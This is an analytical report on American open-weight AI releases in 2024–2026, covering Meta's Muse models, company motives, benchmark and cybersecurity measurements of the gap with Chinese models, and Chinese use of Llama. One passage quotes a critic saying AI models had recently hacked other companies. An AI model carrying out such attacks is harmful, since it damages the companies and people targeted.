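| Date in 2026 | Model | What Meta did with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Kept them closed |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Kept them closed and sold access through a new programming interface |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Kept them closed, then promised five days later to publish a version |
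| 10 August | Muse Glimmer (30 billion parameters) | Published them under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Had not decided at launch |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Kept them closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open (816 billion parameters) | Published them under the Muse Model License |

Meta released its two open models under quite different terms. Muse Glimmer, which Meta distilled from Muse Spark, is small enough for a personal computer. It uses Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the product. Muse Spark Open is far more capable. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), its licence has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use it for free. Presumably the others must pay or get permission.

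Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for each small piece of text it processes. This makes it fast for its size, though the computer must still hold all 816 billion in memory. Meta and Apple ran it on two linked Mac Studio desktops with a combined terabyte of memory, so a foreign laboratory or a small company could easily get the hardware.

Muse Spark Open appears to be the promised open version of Muse Spark 1.2, since the artwork file on Meta's announcement has "1-2-open-weights" in its name. If so, it came ten weeks after the closed version. In those ten weeks Meta also released Muse Spark 1.3 and, three days before Muse Spark Open, the Wonder models, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls the company's most capable. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, described the Wonder models as "true frontier models" to Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new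 frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*. At that point Meta would not say whether it would ever publish their weights.

On 15 October, Wang said that Meta would "generally not open-source our most powerful models", for reasons of "both safety and capabilities", though it meant to keep releasing good open ones (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*). Meta seems to decide case by case, judging by the word "generally" and the history of Muse Spark 1.3. When 1.3 came out, Wang rated it as competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of every current Chinese model (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). So for some weeks in the autumn of 2026, Meta was at least considering whether to publish a model that it believed to be near the frontier and better than any Chinese model.

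### OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI's first well-known release decision came in February 2019, when it published only the smallest version of GPT-2. The company said it was worried that people would use the model to produce misleading text in bulk. It then published larger versions in stages, ending that November with the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was still its best language model. OpenAI sold access to the successor, GPT-3, only through a programming interface, and it published no weights for another general-purpose language model until August 2025.

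Competition seems to have brought OpenAI back to releasing open-weight models. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 reasoning model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been on the wrong side of history about openness. On 5 August 2025, after a delay for more safety tests, OpenAI published gpt-oss, a pair of models with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0. It described the larger one as close in performance to o4-mini, the smaller of two reasoning models it had launched in April. On 7 August it launched GPT-5, a stronger model, but did not release the weights. In October 2025 OpenAI added gpt-oss-safeguard, versions of both gpt-oss models that sort content according to rules a developer writes.

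Google has divided its models in this way from the start, selling Gemini and publishing Gemma, a family of smaller models built with some of the same research. The first Gemma models, released in February 2024, had roughly 2 and 7 billion parameters, and the largest Gemma 4 model, released in April 2026, has 31 billion. Google has not published anything close to its best model, but it has relaxed its licence terms considerably. Its own terms for the early versions listed prohibited uses and reserved a right to restrict access, while it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0.

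Elon Musk's xAI published Grok-1 under Apache 2.0 in March 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its open origins. With 314 billion parameters, Grok-1 was large for its time, but it wasn't among the best models. In August 2025 xAI published Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year, under a licence that forbids using it to train other models. By then xAI was already selling Grok 4. Microsoft's Phi and IBM's Granite are mostly small models with permissive licences. Anthropic has not published the weights of any Claude model.

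### Nvidia, Thinking Machines and Amazon

Other American publishers have no frontier language model to protect. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, publishes the Nemotron family. Some earlier Nemotron models were versions of Llama that Nvidia had trained further. In December 2025 it announced Nemotron 3 in three sizes, from about 30 billion to about 500 billion parameters. Nvidia's own licence allows commercial use, and the company also publishes much of its training data and many details of its methods. This material could help a foreign developer train new models, so test scores may understate how much a Nemotron release gives away.

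Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, made its debut in July 2026 with an open-weight model designed for customers to customise, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. The model fit the company's existing business, which included a service for fine-tuning other developers' open models. Although strong, it did not lead the open-weight field, because Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released the same week, rivalled the leading closed American models on important tests.

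Amazon published Ergo on 1 December 2026 and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models. The company is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud business, so it can offer customers a leading closed model without building one.

### Why companies give models away

Training a large model is expensive, and a company that publishes the weights has to earn the money back in some other way. According to Nolan, the usual reason for withholding weights is that rivals can copy, fine-tune or undercut the model. Meta could ignore this risk in 2024 because it made its money from advertising. Zuckerberg wrote that year that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue "like it does for closed providers".

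Publishing could be profitable for such a company because it pushes down the price of a rival's product. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI charged between $25 and $50 per million tokens of output for three of their leading models, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Suppose a hosting company can run a free open model and charge $2 for the same amount of output. A customer with a task that both models can do will pay $25 only if the closed model's better answer is worth at least $23 more. Otherwise the closed company has to cut its price or lose the customer, and either way it has less money for its next model. The advertising company also gets cheaper AI for its own products and improvements from outside developers.

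The analyst Nick Patience (2026) observes in *Edition 15* that open-weight models can set the price without winning much of the market, since customers can threaten to switch. Axios quotes an investor who expects such models to eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. It also quotes Mozilla's technology chief, who said cheaper models cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks.

Since July 2026, however, Meta has sold access to its models, which makes it one of the closed providers that Zuckerberg was talking about. Patience points out that Muse Spark Open will be good enough for many of the customers Meta needs for Muse Wonder. Meta therefore has a commercial reason to keep its strongest model closed and to put commercial limits in the open model's licence. Wang's stated reasons may also be sincere, but the record doesn't show how much each motive mattered, because safety and profit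 were both reasons to make the same decision.

Nvidia earns money when anyone runs a model on its chips. If a handful of companies ran all the world's AI, they would have the bargaining power to demand lower prices and the scale to design their own chips, as Google and Amazon already do. Thousands of companies running their own open models would be safer customers. Axios describes Nemotron as a bet that customisable AI will increase demand for Nvidia's chips and software.

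Cloud companies are in a similar position, since they rent out the computers. Customers can download Muse Spark Open through services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which earn money if those customers run it on rented machines. These companies often need only that a good open model exists, whoever trained it. By publishing Ergo, Amazon ensures that there is a good open model that isn't Chinese.

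A free model also attracts developers, who build tools for it, find its bugs and make it run faster on new hardware. The company that published it can use all of that work. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Apple's control over the iPhone had limited what Meta could offer its users, and that he did not want to depend on a competitor's closed platform again. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, interprets the August releases as a way to reach people through hardware that Meta does not control. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* gives a simpler explanation: running AI had become expensive, companies wanted control of their models, and Meta had "read the room".

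Constantin suggests a regulatory motive too. The European Union's AI Act exempts free and open models from some paperwork, unless they pose "systemic risk", in which case every duty applies. That would give companies a reason to publish a weaker model and keep their best one closed. Muse Glimmer fits the exemption much better than Muse Spark Open, and this motive probably explains little about the latter, because its commercial limits make it doubtful that the licence counts as free and open.

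None of these motives requires a company to publish its best model. A company can take routine work away from a rival, or sell chips for that work, with a model that is only good enough to do it. A company with a frontier model can therefore publish an older one, get most of the commercial benefit, and still charge for the newest. However, Chinese companies have raised the standard. A developer who can download Kimi for free has little reason to choose a much worse American model, so American companies that want those developers have to publish stronger models than they otherwise might. The most direct evidence is Meta's advertising for Muse Spark Open. The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) reports Meta's claim that the model rivalled the leading Chinese models and in some cases beat them.

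### Zuckerberg's case against concentrated control

Zuckerberg also defends open models for reasons unrelated to Meta's revenue. In 2024 he wrote that they would prevent power over AI from being concentrated in a few companies. He also defended them on safety grounds, arguing that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check.

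Zuckerberg went further in "The Future Is for Everyone", an essay of about 6,500 words that he published on 10 August 2026, the day Muse Glimmer came out. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) quotes him as saying that if a few individuals, businesses or governments, or "AI itself", control superintelligence, the results will be worse for everyone else. He proposes distributing advanced AI so widely that individuals keep power of their own and can check institutions. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said that centralisation worried him more than any specific risk that other people talk about.

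This is a serious objection to the plan of using a lead for safety. The plan gives one country, and in practice two or three of its companies, control of a decisive technology, and relies on them to be careful and then to share it. Someone who doubts that any government or company would give up such an advantage has a reason to prefer a smaller lead, even if it means giving up some safety.

Critics object to Zuckerberg's essay for different reasons. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation. Aguirre asked why Meta thought it or anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable", and noted that AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies. If nobody can control such a system, releasing more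 copies does not help, and Aguirre wants governments to pause advanced development instead. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agrees with Zuckerberg that open models matter, partly because people need them to defend public systems against hacking. But he objects that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's models, even fully open ones. Others dismiss the essay as self-interest. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, calls it "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy", and 404 Media calls it a defence of Meta's own practices.

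Self-interest doesn't make an argument wrong, and Aguirre's objection is more serious. But Aguirre's fear that nobody will control AI is different from Zuckerberg's fear of people who control it too well. Someone who accepts both worries still has to decide which danger is more likely.

Zuckerberg's remedy is also weaker than it sounds, because publishing a model's weights doesn't give people the computers to run it at scale. The owner of two Mac Studios can run one copy of Muse Spark Open, while Meta can run an enormous number of copies of a better model. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument relied on this inequality, because he expected well-equipped institutions to hold everyone else in check. Open weights protect people from a company that might cut off their access or read their data, but they do much less to make a small company or a citizen the equal of a large laboratory.

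Meta's conduct fits the argument only partly. About five weeks before Muse Wonder's launch, Zuckerberg said on the *Sources* podcast that it was "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and then not release them. Constantin regards Wang's policy as close to the opposite. That seems a little harsh, since Meta sells access to Muse Wonder, and Zuckerberg may have meant models that nobody outside a laboratory can use. But selling access leaves Meta in control of the model, and Zuckerberg has a majority of Meta's shareholder votes. He has promised that Meta's independent directors will be able to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them. This would limit his discretion somewhat but leave the decision inside one company.

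The essay's position on China is harder to reconcile with Meta's releases. Zuckerberg wants the United States and other democracies to lead, and he warns that slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to that leadership. If a month matters that much, it should also matter when a Chinese laboratory gets a strong American model a month before it could have built one. Zuckerberg could reply that Chinese models are already as good, or that America gains more than it loses when foreigners build on its technology. Wang seems to hold the second view, though his argument is about influence rather than the lead in capability. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he expects developers in China to use the model and welcomes it, because he thinks that most AI will eventually be open and that its centre of gravity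 should stay in the United States.

Zuckerberg also urged the authorities to reconsider their opposition to distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". The American government had promised a crackdown on Chinese companies that distil American models. If Meta got its way, rivals could learn more freely from closed models and would need published weights less. Each open release would then reduce the American lead by less, but only because the lead would already be smaller.

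### At the frontier or behind it

The argument's second premise, that a domestic company publishes near-frontier weights, is therefore true only if "near" is read loosely. Llama 3.1 405B fits this premise best. It was Meta's strongest model and matched leading closed models on many tests, but it came out 16 months after GPT-4, which had reached roughly the same level in March 2023. Muse Spark Open is the other candidate, but Meta had at least two stronger models by the time it released this one.

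The companies that published their best models were mostly behind their rivals. Meta was in that position until 2025, and Nvidia and Thinking Machines were in it afterwards. OpenAI, Google and xAI kept their strongest models closed and sold access to them. This is roughly what Mladenovic and colleagues' model predicts, since a company far enough behind gains more from openness than it loses by helping those ahead. Meta's change of policy in 2026 is the best test of this prediction, because the same company under the same chief executive stopped publishing its best models as they improved. The test is imperfect because Meta also got new leadership for its AI work, and the first closed Muse Spark was still behind its rivals.

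If this explanation is right, the leading laboratories are unlikely to give away the American lead while they can charge for their best models. A company is more likely to do so if it can afford to train a near-frontier model but has too few paying customers to profit from keeping it closed. Meta fitted that description in 2024, and Patience thinks it may still struggle to find customers because it has neither a cloud business nor a sales force for large companies. If Muse Wonder sells badly, Meta will have less to lose by publishing the weights of the model that succeeds it, and Wang's use of "generally" leaves the company free to do so.

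## Measurements of how far open and Chinese models trail the frontier

In 2026 most estimates put the best Chinese models between three and eight months behind the best publicly available American models. The estimates differ mainly because researchers used different tests. These measurements give rough values for the release lag r and for D, the time a rival would need without the release. They suggest that the release of Llama 3.1 405B shortened the United States' lead in usable capability by between one and four months in 2024. The American open models of late 2026 barely shortened it, because Chinese companies already had better ones or soon did.

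### Turning test scores into days

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how far major open models have lagged behind closed ones since May 2024. He took each open model's score on the day its weights came out and found when a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as well. The scores come from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale.

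| Open model | Weights published | First closed model at that level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 23 July 2024 | GPT-4o | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 20 January 2025 | o1-preview | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 27 July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 4 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days |

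Raschka names the matching closed model for the last two. For the other three, the table lists a leading closed model released on the date implied by the lag.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index that day with 368 points. K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was the best open model in the world with 337, and Ergo was the best American one with 323. Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further behind than K3.1 Pro.

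Because companies release models at intervals, a small difference in score can change a lag by months. On the research organisation Epoch AI's own index, DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than o1-preview but lower than the full o1. OpenAI released the scored version of o1 on 17 December 2024. Raschka's method would therefore give R1 a lag of 34 days on Epoch AI's scores, instead of 130.

### Estimates of the gap in general capability

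The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months from 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, which favors open models. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average gap is six months.

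The longer figure fits the scores better. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, 8 points is almost seven months of progress. Before reasoning models arrived, the pace was about 6 points a year, so a one-month lag in 2026 represents more than twice the capability gap it did in early 2024.

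Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, and that every model at the frontier has been American. The average gap for open models from all countries was probably shorter, because some of the best ones in those years were American or French. By 2026 the best open models and the best Chinese models were mostly the same, although Alibaba kept some of its strongest Qwen models closed.

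The American government's estimates of the lag are among the longest. In May, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI assumes that a model i with ability θᵢ succeeds at a task j of difficulty δⱼ with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), which is one half when ability equals difficulty and approaches 1 as ability rises further above difficulty. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the test results.

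On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched a day earlier, has 1,260. So if DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this newer Chinese model performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was six months old when GLM-5.2 came out.

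Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates for open models, estimated in September that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. It used data from the testing organisation METR on the hardest tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need to do them. This length has been doubling about every four months, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A gap of 4.4 months therefore means the best closed model can handle tasks about twice as long as the best open model can.

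In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say they think it is a mistake to use one set of benchmarks for the whole period. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and test each era's models on benchmarks from that era. In each era, a leading laboratory jumps ahead with a breakthrough, and the others then work out what it did. With each new era, open models have taken about half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model.

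The gap has halved only twice across the three eras, which is little evidence for a forecast. But if the gap does move in cycles, a laboratory's lead is longest just after a breakthrough, when it may have the most reason to stop and test. An average over the whole cycle would understate the lead it has then.

### The gap in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, the gap between open and closed models is also the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can run an equally capable model without safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, puts the gap at four to seven months. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

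The two ends of the July range come from different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a vulnerability, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute gives the second result less weight because it has few such networks.

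The gap may not stay this narrow. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances in cyber capability that UK AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before those advances, and UK AISI warns that this catch-up does not predict how soon open models will match the newer ones.

Kimi K3 trailed the strongest American models in cyber tests in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The assessment also tested K3 on 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious result,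 running code of its own choosing, while the strongest models did so for about 20 of the vulnerabilities.

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, was six to seven months behind the frontier. That is at the upper end of the British range, which is consistent with the gap having widened after April, but the two organisations used different tests.

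### Why Kimi K3 had several different lags

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the release of its weights for 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was one of the largest open models ever, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). It beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of building web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) says it reset the AI race overnight, but other tests supported a much less dramatic conclusion.

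| Yardstick | How far Kimi K3 trailed |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (preliminary) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | More than 7 months |

The figure in the second row is Raschka's, and the others are from scaling01. Raschka counts from the release of the weights, which came 11 days after the launch, but this explains only a small part of the difference.

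Most of the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. Moonshot published results for 35 of them, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or long documents. The Intelligence Index also favours areas where K3 is strong, giving 58% of its weight to agentic work and short coding problems. That weighting may suit a customer choosing a coding assistant, but a government worried about cyberattacks should pay more attention to the British and American security tests.

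A benchmark can completely hide a gap between the best models when it is saturated, meaning that they get nearly everything right. On a test of competition mathematics, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5%, too close to separate them. On PortBench, where models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. Saturation also makes it hard to convert percentages into time. Caixin Global (2026) reports from Stanford's AI Index that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart, but that could represent weeks or many months of progress, depending on how much room for improvement the tests leave.

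Developers also tune their models to well-known tests. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so nobody can train a model on its tasks. According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but it was eight months behind in CAISI's tests. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi expected K3 to be less impressive in practice than in tests. He thought it was at least four months behind overall, and his median guess was six.

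The case against public benchmarks is not conclusive. PortBench measures a particular skill, and Chinese models may just be bad at it. CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to lead, although it committed to its tests before seeing the results. Some methods also put open models at a disadvantage. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models it tested, and says this probably made them look slightly weaker than they are.

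### Counting models that companies have not released

All of these lags would be longer if researchers could count every model from the day it first worked. Anthropic gave its employees access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and offered the model to selected partners on 7 April. It released Fable 5, which scaling01 estimates to be about as capable as Mythos Preview, to the public on 9 June. Amazon's Ergo, which matched Fable 5, came out 175 days after it. If Mythos Preview was already at that level, Ergo's lag was 238 days counting from the partners' access and up to 280 days counting from the employees'.

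Counting a stronger unreleased model does not always change the measured lag. Kimi K3 was well below Mythos Preview, so including Mythos Preview did not change the date when the frontier first reached K3's level. The unreleased model matters much more for forecasts of how long China will need to catch up. From the trend of Chinese models on Epoch AI's index, scaling01 expected them to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its limited release. The trend for Moonshot alone gave a date of late December 2026.

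On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 by 4 November, sooner than forecast. That was 148 days after Fable 5's launch and 211 days after Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to its partners. The comparison with the forecast is loose because the forecast was for a different index, on which Chinese models do worse.

These dates show roughly how long American companies could have paused without losing their lead. If Anthropic had stopped in April, after finishing Mythos Preview, for the six months in Aschenbrenner's example, and Chinese progress had continued as it did, Anthropic would have resumed about a month before a Chinese company had a similar model. If it had stopped in June, when Fable 5 came out, Moonshot would have passed that model's level before the six months were over.

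### What Llama 3.1 405B gave Chinese laboratories in July 2024

Llama 3.1 405B was probably better than anything Chinese laboratories had published when Meta released it on 23 July 2024. Epoch AI gives it a score of 129.05. The highest-scoring Chinese model at the time was Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, with 125.71, followed by DeepSeek-V2 with 124.41. The gap between Llama and Qwen2 equaled almost seven months of progress at the pace of those years.

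China's lag is harder to determine. The first closed model to score as well as Qwen2-72B was the original GPT-4 of March 2023, which would put China 16 months behind in July 2024. But GPT-4's score of 125.96 has an error range of more than 12 points. If its true score was slightly lower than Qwen2's, the first closed model in Epoch AI's data to match Qwen2 was Claude 3 Opus, from the end of February 2024, and China was less than five months behind. The error ranges for Llama and Qwen2 also overlap. Epoch AI has no scores for some closed Chinese models of the time, such as 01.AI's Yi-Large, so a Chinese company may have had a better model than Qwen2.

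Llama's advantage was brief. Alibaba published Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 129.40, on 19 September, 58 days after Llama 3.1. If that result is too close to count, the advantage lasted until 26 December, 156 days after Llama 3.1, when DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3, which scored 133.13.

These dates can go into the formula for the lead, min(D, r + a). Llama 3.1 405B scored about the same as GPT-4o and three points higher than the original GPT-4, so its release lag, r, was closer to the 71 days since GPT-4o's launch than to the 16 months since GPT-4's. Counting from GPT-4o's launch, D was 129 days if Qwen2.5 was the first Chinese model to catch up and 227 days if DeepSeek-V3 was. If a Chinese laboratory needed 30 days to get Llama running (a), it could use a model of this level after 101 days. The release would then have shortened the American lead by 28 days if Qwen2.5 caught up first, or by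 126 days if DeepSeek-V3 did.

That loss was real, but much smaller than the 16-month lag might suggest. It may have been larger than estimated, because Alibaba and DeepSeek could learn from Llama while building their own models.

### What American open models added by December 2026

By December 2026, Chinese laboratories already had a better model than the best American open model. Raschka's figures give Ergo a release lag (r) of 175 days behind Fable 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 after at most 148 days, so D was already shorter than r when Ergo was released. The formula therefore gives the same lead with or without Amazon's release. Other countries also gained little from Ergo, because they could already download K3.1 Pro.

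Meta's Muse Spark Open came out on 15 October, 20 days before K3.1 Pro. Since Raschka ranks Ergo as the best American open model, Muse Spark Open presumably scored no higher than Ergo's 323 points. If it was ahead of the Chinese models in October, its lead lasted less than three weeks, and many organisations would need longer than that to start using it.

This conclusion applies to general benchmarks. An American open model could still be better at a particular task or cheaper to run, and an overall score does not capture these advantages. For example, Raschka's model gallery lists Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters, well under half as many as Kimi K3, so a developer with few chips might prefer it.

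An American open-weight release would affect the country's lead again if it came close to the best closed models. If an American company had matched Fable 5 with an open model 30 days after its launch, and a Chinese laboratory had needed another 30 days to get that model running, the laboratory would have had the capability after 60 days instead of 148. The American lead would have been almost three months shorter. In December, Fable 5.2 still scored 31 points more than K3.1 Pro, so a release of this kind could still have narrowed the gap.

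Meta may have come close to making one with Muse Spark 1.3, which Wang said was competitive with Fable 5.1. If he was right, and Meta had published the weights when it launched the model on 2 September, Chinese developers could have downloaded a model of this level 63 days before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro.

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the US government commit tens of billions of dollars to pay for American open models that meet standards of performance and safety. He argues that the world will otherwise depend on Chinese models with weaker safeguards, and that the United States would be more credible in negotiating rules for frontier open models if it had some of its own. Those are reasons to accept a shorter American lead, but the programme would still shorten it, because Chinese laboratories could use any American open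 models that were better than the Chinese ones.

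## How foreign developers have used American weights

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Chinese companies hurried to build their own language models, and many started from Meta's Llama and its architecture. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and its DigiChina project, describes this as a short phase. It reports that by September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen had passed Llama to become the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face.

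"Built on Llama" can mean several things. A developer can download the weights and train them further, which skips pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from trillions of words. Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca, an early project, did this with Chinese text. A developer can also copy the architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers and operations inside the model, and train new weights from scratch. Or a developer can use the software that programmers have written to run and fine-tune Llama. Only the first use depends directly on Meta publishing the weights, since Meta could have described the architecture in a paper without releasing the model. The software depends on publication indirectly, because few people write tools for a model they can't download.

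### Yi and the copied architecture

The investor Kai-Fu Lee started 01.AI in June 2023, and the company published its first Yi models that November. A developer posting on Hugging Face as ehartford soon pointed out that Yi had exactly Llama's architecture, except for two renamed tensors (blocks of weights), and asked 01.AI to restore Llama's names so that existing tools would work with Yi. Richard Lin, 01.AI's open-source director, agreed and apologised. He said engineers had renamed parts of the code during experiments and forgotten to change them back.

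Some people on the thread thought 01.AI was trying to get around Meta's licence, which barred developers from using Llama to improve other language models. A developer of Hugging Face's software replied that the licence did not cover Hugging Face's code for running Llama-type models. TechNode (2023) reported that 01.AI defended itself by saying Yi drew on public results and the proven structure of GPT.

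In February 2024 the New York Times wrote that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains open models, replied that the newspaper had misread an online thread. 01.AI had trained its model, Yi, from scratch on its own English and Chinese data, and Meta had not disclosed Llama 2's training data or training code. The main features of Llama 2's design also came from outside Meta. Google researchers introduced one in 2020 and another in 2023, and researchers at Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, introduced Llama's method of tracking word order in 2021.

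EleutherAI was right about the weights, but 01.AI did benefit from Llama. In its technical report, *Yi* (2024), the company says it based its model code on Llama's implementation, with a few modifications. It also thanks the Llama community for reducing the work of building from scratch. Its engineers also used other American software, including Nvidia's Megatron and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, which they could have used even if Meta had never published a model.

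Yi-34B, the larger of 01.AI's first two models, roughly matched GPT-3.5, which was then about a year old. By January 2025 the company was concentrating on smaller models for particular industries, a choice that Lee defended in KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*. Llama's design probably helped 01.AI start quickly, but the company did not become a lasting rival to the leading American laboratories.

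### DeepSeek's early design and its small R1 models

DeepSeek's first general language model, from late 2023, also had a "LLaMA-like" design, as the blogger 152334h wrote in *DeepSeek Core Readings 1*. The company trained it from scratch on two trillion tokens. DeepSeek tagged the 67-billion-parameter version with the "llama" architecture on Hugging Face, so software written for Llama could load it.

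DeepSeek soon replaced this design. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them for each token. V3 also has a form of attention that DeepSeek had tested in V2. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and then made R1 from it, so R1, which alarmed American investors in January 2025, did not start from Llama's weights.

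DeepSeek used Meta's Llama weights for some of the smaller models it published with R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, it fine-tuned six existing open models for two or three passes each over 800,000 examples. Four were Qwen models, and two were Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The Llama versions were distilled from a Chinese model into American weights, whereas American companies usually complain about distillation in the other direction. DeepSeek released all six under the permissive MIT licence, but the programmer Simon Willison was not sure that Meta's licence allowed this for the Llama versions.

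The paper also mentions a minor use of Llama 2 13B, which DeepSeek tried as a grader in a safety test, found unreliable and replaced with GPT-4o, a closed model.

### ChatBIT and other military research

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a Llama model they had fine-tuned for military questions. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported the work for Reuters that November in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. The researchers wanted ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence, and later to help with strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. They did not say whether it was in service.

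The fine-tuning used only 100,000 records of military dialogue. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called this a drop in the ocean compared with the trillions of tokens used in ordinary training, and questioned what it achieved. That comparison is a little unfair, because fine-tuning needs much less data than pre-training. 01.AI, for example, used fewer than 10,000 examples to turn Yi into a chatbot.

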